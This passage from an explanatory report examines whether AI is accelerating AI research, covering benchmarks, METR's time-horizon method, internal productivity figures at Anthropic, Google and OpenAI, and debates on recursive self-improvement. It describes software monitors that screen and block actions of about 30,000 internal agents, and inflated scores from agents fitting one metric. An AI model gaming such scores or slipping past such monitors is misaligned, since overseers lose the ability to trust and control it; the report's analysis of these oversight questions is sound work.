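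The score has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor performs by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model performs after training on correct answers. A method that produces performance $s$ recovers this share of the gap:

$$\frac{s - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{floor}}}$$

The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who worked for roughly a week. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, recovering 97% would mean a score of 79.4%, and recovering 23% would mean 64.6%.

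However, the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per hour of agent work, so buying ten times the human hours was affordable. The result is therefore better evidence of what a company can get for its money than of whether an agent is a better researcher than a person, hour for hour. Value for money may matter more for the pace of AI development.

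The more serious weakness is that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". A method that works only on small test models does not help to build a successor. The transfer problem may come from the kind of selection that inflated the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores on small tests. Agents that run many experiments against one score tend to find methods that suit the particular models and data they use. But human researchers also find that ideas from small models fail on large ones, so the problem isn't unique to agents.

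The agents designed the experiments, which is more than carrying out someone else's instructions, but they could use Anthropic's scoring rubric at every point to see whether they were making progress. Researchers choosing a problem for a new model seldom have such a score, and part of their work is deciding what to measure.

### Choosing the next step

Research tests differ in how much people decide before the agent starts.

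| Test | What people fixed | What they left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | The program, the goal and the checks | Which changes to try |
| *PostTrainBench* | The base model, the benchmark and the computing time | The data and the training method |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | The problem and the scoring rubric | The hypotheses and experiments |
| Next research step | The investigation and all the work so far | One suggestion |
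| METR's evaluation design task | The kind of product wanted | What to measure and how |

The first three tests mostly measure whether an agent can reach a goal that someone else has set. OpenAI's automated "research intern" also works toward goals set by others, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The last two tests come closer to measuring whether an agent can choose what to investigate, though neither requires it to pick a problem worth months of a laboratory's time.

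To test how well Claude chooses next steps in research, Anthropic went through records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, gave various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

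The rise amounts to about 17 of the 129 moments. At that sample size, each percentage has a standard error of just over four points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The way Anthropic chose the moments has a much larger effect. In each one, the researcher was already known to have gone wrong, which makes almost any sensible alternative look good. Anthropic checked this with 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If detours and strong choices were equally common, a model that won 64% of comparisons at detours and 20% at strong choices would win 42% overall. If one choice in ten were a detour, it would win about 24%. It would win most comparisons only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' choices were detours.

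Anthropic acknowledges the selection and presents the test as a way to compare models, which is a fair use of it. The judge is another reason for doubt. Nobody carried out the suggestions, so the judge had to predict where each would have led, and it belongs to the same family as the models being tested. Recognising when a researcher is about to take a detour would be a very useful ability, but the test doesn't measure it, because Anthropic had located the detours in advance.

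### Why research skill is getting harder to measure

METR has long summarised a model's ability with a time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed experts on RE-Bench and other software tasks. If a task takes a person time $t$ and the model's horizon is $h$, the method assumes a success rate of

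$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. A task as long as the horizon gives a success rate of one half. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a horizon of ten hours has an 80% chance only on tasks that take people two and a half hours or less. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

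Anthropic reports a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and says the horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to four. METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because the task set had too few longer tasks to test it properly.

Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every four months, a new set of 50 tasks would need twice as many expert hours four months later.

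The conversion from human time to difficulty is also uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and those that take 30. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons thus required less improvement in AI ability than the more recent growth.

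Another reanalysis found the trend more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis also could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger experts, which might bias the trend.

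METR published a broader set of tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated publicly available models on skills relevant to AI research and concluded that these skills are also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks are more open-ended than the original ones, and METR estimates that some would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

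In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. However, Newsroom America also reports progress on this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. Presumably a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough to use. In another open-ended task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

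These tasks matter because a system that improves itself without people has to decide how to judge its own successors. They are slow to score because a researcher has to read each proposed evaluation and judge whether it would reveal anything, whereas a computer can time a thousand versions of a training program overnight. Researchers may also disagree about the scores, and there are too few of them for large samples. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

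Trials with human participants have also become harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time a person takes to finish one task no longer measures how much work gets done.

Critics suspect that even accurate benchmark scores overstate what agents can do in a real laboratory. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones researchers face, because the results must be marked automatically. For the same models at 80% reliability, Naam calculates that time horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as those Google measured on its own.

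The ratios depend on an indirect conversion from general benchmark scores to time horizons. They may also reflect requests that nobody could have met, an objection that Naam lists among the responses to the article. If 15% of a company's requests were impossible as written, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, it would have to complete all the others. Benchmark designers usually try to remove impossible tasks, but this also removes a test of whether an agent can recognize that a line of research is a dead end.

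## Measurements inside AI companies

Records from inside an AI company can show whether its models are improving faster, which no benchmark can. The people who build a benchmark choose the task, prepare the computer and write the scoring program in advance. A company's researchers have to decide for themselves what to work on, wait for computing time, fit their changes into other people's code and abandon ideas that worked only on small models. If AI shortens the coding but not the wait for computing time, that wait still slows the company's progress, but benchmark scores don't measure it.

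Nobody can compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company whose staff don't have Claude. While its models were getting better at research, Anthropic was also hiring people and buying chips, so faster progress has several possible causes. Companies choose what to measure, and they have commercial reasons to withhold the figures that would be most useful to competitors.

### Code and staff estimates at Anthropic

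As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because the tracking has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much faster work gets done. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. Engineers also give Claude work that they would otherwise have left undone. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated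 that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would probably never have done this work without Claude, so the fixes did not save four years in developing its next model.

Even a true eightfold gain in coding would not make a whole project eight times as fast. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$ and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

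$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computer hardware, describes how little a whole project may speed up when only one part of it does. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic met this limit when people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. A Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

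Staff estimates of their own productivity are also high. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Claude let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in the company's February risk report, criticised its sample size, questions and framing, and cited earlier research in which people had judged such effects poorly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff voting with emoji in informal polls put the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times.

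Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Another copy of Claude judged the results, and the mix of tasks may have changed as staff learned what Claude could do.

### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) presents a more ambitious measure. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL3, people and AI collaborate. At AL4, AI leads. A person gives a high-level goal and Claude does most of the work from start to finish, while the person supervises, checks the work and makes the final decision.

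*Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) gives the example of a data pipeline that fails overnight. An engineer can give Claude the error report and tell it to fix the problem. Claude then reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes up what it did. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

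Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records, internal messages and other documents. It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

Anthropic acknowledges that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective. Much of the work may be close to that line, so a modest improvement in Claude or a slightly more generous grader could shift a lot of it from collaborating to leading at once. The rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore good evidence that the way people work has changed, but a poor measure of how much. It also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of staff time and now took none, while everything else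 took as long as before, the work overall would be only 1.35 times as fast.

Supervision at this scale relies mostly on software rather than on a person watching each action. About 30,000 agents work inside Anthropic at any moment, and in August they made more than a billion decisions. Software checked actions before they took effect and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000 in the month. Other software flagged about 100,000 conversation records a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

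### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside review is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team did not test the unreleased models. Most of its members concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

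The public part of the case depends on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration is the slope of that score since October 2025 divided by its slope before then. This ratio varies a good deal with the method of analysis.

| Analysis | New rate relative to the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
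| Earlier estimate, before the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Alternative methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| A single jump, then a steeper trend | 1.63 after the jump |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. Brinsa notes that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

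Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased internal models rule out one way the public models alone could be read, as a single large jump with the arrival of Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. A jump combined with a lasting speed-up is still possible. When dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched it quite well. A fairly slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later progress look more dramatic.

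METR offers two possible reasons the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the older scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is not real.

The index can also miss improvements that matter for research. Anthropic's August risk report describes an internal-only model that scored 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the index, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the same model made a large jump on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's own researchers.

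### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It suspects that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the share. One described trying many ideas that people would once have skipped because each took a day or two to code, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

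If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI progress would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is a large effect but smaller than the headline figure.

It is also far below the twelvefold gain in the staff polls. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two can be consistent. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In her model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Let $g_C$ and $g_A$ be the growth rates of the two before the acceleration. For total progress to double while compute grows as before, efficiency has to grow faster than it used to by a factor of

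$$\frac{2(g_A + g_C) - g_C}{g_A} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

If compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, the factor is three. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need computing power as well as labour. Cotra assumes that computing power and labour matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, and tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. She estimates a range of four to nine times, then raises it to perhaps ten because the easiest discoveries run out.

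Ten is close to twelve, but the agreement is weak support for either number. If labour mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 on labour instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery would take only 4.8 times as much labour. The model does explain why people can feel many times more productive while their company's progress only doubles, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up still has to wait for chips and may fail.

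### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The deleted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could reveal where deletions affected its conclusions, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the central question.

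There are reasons both to trust and to question that judgment. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Claude for the analysis. Anthropic offered one team member a job during talks with the company. The member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises deletions.

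Anthropic's August risk report shows that an outsider's assessment can depend heavily on seeing the private figures. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

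The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much. Progress at that pace crosses the threshold if automation by AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Cotra reads the November assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under METR's central estimates, that conclusion depends on whether AI has to account for the whole doubling or only most of it.

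### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. Parts of the work have become automated, but people remain involved. Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

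AI also does much of the coding at Google, where it writes over 75% of production code. The share of code changes with about that level of AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, though about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. This heavy use of AI makes the finding of no speed-up more interesting than it would be at a company that hardly used it. Either writing code was not what limited Google's progress, or the benefits take longer than a few months to reach a finished model.

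In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. A lab can meet this loose definition without progressing any faster. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks that autumn, but faster releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement. The interview may reflect a change since the October report's data, but it included no new measurement.

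OpenAI has published less about how its staff work. 吕 reports that the company's automated "research intern" is weakest at deciding what to do, and that people often have to step in on tasks longer than four hours. This may be consistent with OpenAI's statement that the intern can do work that would take a skilled researcher a few days, since an agent can finish in four hours what takes a person much longer.

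OpenAI has, however, published one measurement that other companies usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss, $L$, of the company's models, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text after its general training. It is the same kind of cross-entropy penalty that Microsoft's team used to train its action model. Perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of two means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

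*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

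A sevenfold change in this slope does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about what the loss leaves out. Two broader capability indexes show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch is that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

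The break may also have little to do with AI doing research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then quickly applied two years of accumulated human research and spare computing power. This explanation fits the timing at least as well as AI-driven research does. If it is right, the rapid fall will end once OpenAI has caught up. A sustained fall would suggest a lasting cause, possibly AI.

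### Why the companies' results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from the companies measuring different things. Anthropic's 26% is a share of its research and development work, while Google's 88% is a share of code changes. A change on which an engineer repeatedly guided an AI could count as collaboration on Anthropic's scale, so about 12% of Google's changes might be roughly comparable to the work that Claude leads. The companies could then be closer than their conclusions suggest, though nobody has rated both on the same scale.

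The companies' earlier rates of progress also differ. A company can look as if it is accelerating because its earlier progress was unusually slow. Earlier progress may have been slow on Anthropic's index, and it probably was in OpenAI's pretraining. Google's index had risen steadily, so the same amount of help from AI might be harder to see in it.

A company that reports acceleration in a safety report may have to add safeguards, which gives it a reason to be cautious about claiming any. An executive explaining heavy spending has a reason to emphasize acceleration. According to 吕, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, has called recursive self-improvement central to the case for investing in AI. These incentives are consistent with the difference between Google's report and Kavukcuoglu's interview, but they do not prove either wrong.

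The companies may actually be moving at different speeds. One might have better internal models, give its agents more freedom or depend less on scarce computing power. To find out, outside evaluators would need similar access to each company and would have to use the same index for all of them. A company could also create a partial control group by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others. Because the teams share code and ideas, this comparison would probably understate the model's benefit.

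### Which jobs have shrunk

The largest measured change is in writing code and running experiments, which are not among the six roles. As in Microsoft's project, the models make the attempts and people do most of the other jobs.

| Role | What the company evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Set the goal | Little change; even when Claude leads, a person gives it the goal |
| Supply tasks and environments | Unclear; none of the published figures measures it separately |
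| Judge results | Much smaller for routine code and monitoring; people still make final decisions |
| Design the learning method | Smaller in its details; people still lead the most important parts |
| Approve the new version | No evidence of change |
| Choose what to investigate next | Little change, though models make more of the suggestions |

Judging has shrunk the most of the six human roles. Software reviews Anthropic's code before people do and selects the few agent records that people read. People's remaining judgments matter more because each now covers far more work.

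Designing the learning method has changed less. Models can quickly code and test a proposed training method, but Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

Choosing what to investigate may have become a bigger job. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. When an experiment took a week to code, many weak proposals were dropped because of the time they would take, but now someone has to reject them.

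## Expert judgement: rival architectures and forecasts

Experts disagree about whether models like today's could take over choosing and rejecting research ideas. Some expect more training and computing power to be enough. Others want to rebuild the learning system or give it a model of the world to plan with, and a few object to the idea of a "self" that improves.

### Are present architectures enough?

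Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI can advance a long way without original ideas. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes most progress in the field as a cycle in which researchers enlarge a working model, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and enlarge it again. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. An agent that could run this cycle would keep producing better models even if it never had such an idea, though Clark expects it to progress more slowly than one that did.

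Agents have become much better at the routine part of research. On CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of data-science competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in 16 months. In both tests, however, the agents did not have to decide what was worth doing.

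Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same argument, but Clark co-wrote it, so it adds little independent support. In the June 2026 article, Anthropic also admits that today's methods and architectures may not produce research judgement. The company suggests that judgement may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. It also describes a future in which more data and computing power do not produce judgement, and progress stalls until someone replaces the transformer. Anthropic considers this unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving.

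The comparison with jokes is weaker than it looks because a model can learn from millions of jokes, while a laboratory makes few large research decisions and may wait months to find out whether one worked. Training on smaller decisions with quicker results might help, if the skill carries over to larger ones.

If the transformer is the obstacle, agents could look for a replacement by testing many designs in small training runs. Clark notes that researchers automated an early version of this search years ago. But designs that work well at small scale often fail at large scale, and Clark doesn't count on agents to solve the problem. If no frontier model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent the fix.

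*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment that tested research judgement more directly. Researchers gave models the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. The models had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the people who wrote the papers graded the work. The models managed the engineering but did very badly at the rest. They made little use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. The graders may have been stricter because each had already chosen their own approach to the question, but that would not explain why the models persisted with failed approaches.

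OpenAI's records are consistent with this. By mid-August, its research agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every day of human work, Fortune reported. Yet tasks such as deciding what to do, or whether to continue, made up only a small share of the text the agents produced, according to 龙 in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*. But text is a poor measure of decisions, because a decision to stop a project can take one sentence while coding it takes thousands of lines.

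Clark's own main doubt in May was about AI's creativity. He cited a project in which a Gemini system tackled about 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians running the project found interesting. AI has since settled far harder mathematical problems, which weakens this doubt. But nobody can check in advance whether a research programme is worth a year's computing budget, the way a mathematician can check a finished proof.

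### Agents that never stop learning

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that models trained on human data will struggle to get beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn continually from their own actions, over long periods, with rewards that come from the results. A shopping agent of this kind would learn from every delivery and refund without waiting for its developer to train a new version.

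Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, share the diagnosis and propose a design. They say that current AI has "outsourced" its learning to people, who collect the data, choose the order of the training stages and adjust the rewards. After release, a model learns essentially nothing more. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, can switch between poking at it, watching another child use it and stopping to think, without anyone scheduling the change.

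Their design has three parts. System A learns by observing, such as by predicting what comes next in a video, and System B learns by acting, through trial and error. System M controls both, using signals such as uncertainty and prediction errors to decide what the agent should learn from and when it should act. Suppose a shop redesigns its checkout and the shopping agent's predictions start to fail. System M could pause purchases, have System A learn from the new pages and then let System B train on a copy. This would give an agent much of the control over its own learning that Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition.

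System M itself stays fixed during an agent's lifetime, and a slower process modelled on evolution improves it between lifetimes. Let $\phi$ play the part of the agent's genes, which specify System M and the starting states of the other two systems, $A_0$ and $B_0$. The agent then learns for $K$ steps in an environment $Env$:

$$A_{i+1}, B_{i+1} = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, Env)$$

The outer process searches for the $\phi$ that minimises a loss over the whole lifetime:

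$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\ B_0{:}B_K)$$

The agent $\Pi$ changes during each lifetime, and the update rule $f$ changes only between lifetimes. People would make only the loss and the environments by hand. That would greatly reduce human work, but people would still set the goal and define success.

Dupoux and colleagues expect the search to need millions of simulated lifetimes, because each one gives the outer process a single data point. If a lifetime took ten hours on one chip, the limit in *PostTrainBench*, a million of them would occupy 10,000 chips for about six weeks. A large company could afford that, but not a million lifetimes that were each as long and expensive as training a leading model.

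This is still a blueprint without a working system, and Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away. The evidence supports their diagnosis better than their remedy. Models suffer from catastrophic forgetting, but the chess-playing agents improved by revising their own notes and tools, so some learning after release is possible without a new architecture. Continual learning also matters less to a company whose agents build its next model than to an agent that has to improve on the job, such as a household robot.

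### Planning with a world model

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of that proposal, has long argued that an agent needs a world model to plan well. In 2022 he published a design that combines a world model learned from observation, a planner, and a "configurator" that sets the system up for each task.

Planning in such a system is a search. The agent starts from a description of the present situation, $s_0$. For a possible series of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$, the world model $W$ predicts each next situation, and a cost function $C$ measures how far that situation is from the goal. The agent picks the series with the lowest total cost:

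$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C(s_{t+1}), \qquad s_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t)$$

It then takes the first action, observes the result and plans again. If the basket contains a large jacket, the shopping agent would predict that "place order" leads to the wrong parcel and "edit size" leads to the right one, so it would choose "edit size". An ordinary language-model agent can also reason about consequences, but its design does not make it compare predicted outcomes before it acts.

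LeCun wants the world model to predict a compact description of the next situation instead of every pixel. The shopping agent's model, for example, can track which jacket is in the basket without predicting the advertisement beside it. Dupoux and colleagues report that V-JEPA video models, which are built on this principle, capture physics better and transfer quickly to robots. In games, the programs MuZero and Dreamer have combined learned world models with planning and reached superhuman play.

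Longer plans are harder because prediction errors accumulate. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, all 20 steps of a 20-step prediction will be right only 36% of the time. Replanning after every action limits the damage, unless the agent can't undo the first action.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested whether existing agents would benefit from a world model supplied to them. They gave nine models four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a simulated home, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. Before acting, an agent could try any action in an exact copy of the environment, so the predictions were always right.

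| Model | Success without the world model | Success with it | Tasks on which the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | nearly 100% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average. The averages appear to cover 684 tasks, so gains of one or two points could easily be due to chance, though Llama's eight-point loss probably isn't. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate every action first, performance fell further. On questions about pictures, with a video generator as the world model, average accuracy changed by at most one point.

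The agents often failed to make good use of correct predictions. Some repeatedly simulated the same few actions without making progress. In the picture questions, others used the world model to confirm a single guess when they should have compared several. Agents that called the world model more also failed more often, but that may be because they called it when they were already stuck.

These results are weak evidence against LeCun's design, in which the planner consults the world model at every step and compares the outcomes automatically. They do show that adding an accurate simulator to an existing agent isn't enough, though training the agent to use it might be. None of the nine models had practised with this tool, and Qian and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning that rewards useful simulations. They didn't test Claude or Gemini, and newer models may use the tool better.

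Whether a world model must come first probably depends on the work. A software agent can run a program and see the result, so it often doesn't need to predict it. A robot carrying a glass, or an agent about to spend someone's money, can't try every option in reality. AI research falls in between. Small experiments need few resources, but an agent would benefit greatly from predicting whether an idea will still work in a training run that takes months.

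### Which "self" improves?

The idea of a machine that designs better machines goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, wrote in 2008 about an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. AI companies now use the term for models that help build the next model, which is a separate system with new weights.

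The essay *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes between easy and hard versions of self-improvement. In the easy version, AI researchers replace the human researchers and develop other, better AI. In the hard version, an AI changes its own design while keeping its memories and goals. The evidence from AI companies concerns the easy version. The Darwin Gödel Machine came a little closer to the hard version because it rewrote its own scaffold, but it did not change the underlying model.

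Salvaggio asks what the "self" is when a company supplies the chips, the goals and the tests. He quotes the observation that each improvement loop is "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". On this view, "Can AI improve itself?" is too vague to answer. A more useful question is which judgement an automatic signal has replaced, and how good that signal is. Companies have found good signals for programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Salvaggio argues that progress in these fields doesn't imply progress in the other skills a self-improving system would need.

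He also expects a closed loop to run out of variety, because a thousand agents built on one model share the same training and tend towards the same ideas. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly supports this concern, since it made little progress without its archive of varied versions. But software maintained that archive, so variety doesn't have to come from people.

A company could replace all its researchers with agents and go on producing better models, whatever counts as the "self", so Salvaggio's question doesn't rule out the easy version of self-improvement. The question does clarify who is responsible, because the company's managers would still be choosing to run the loop and pay for it.

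### Forecasts and what they predict

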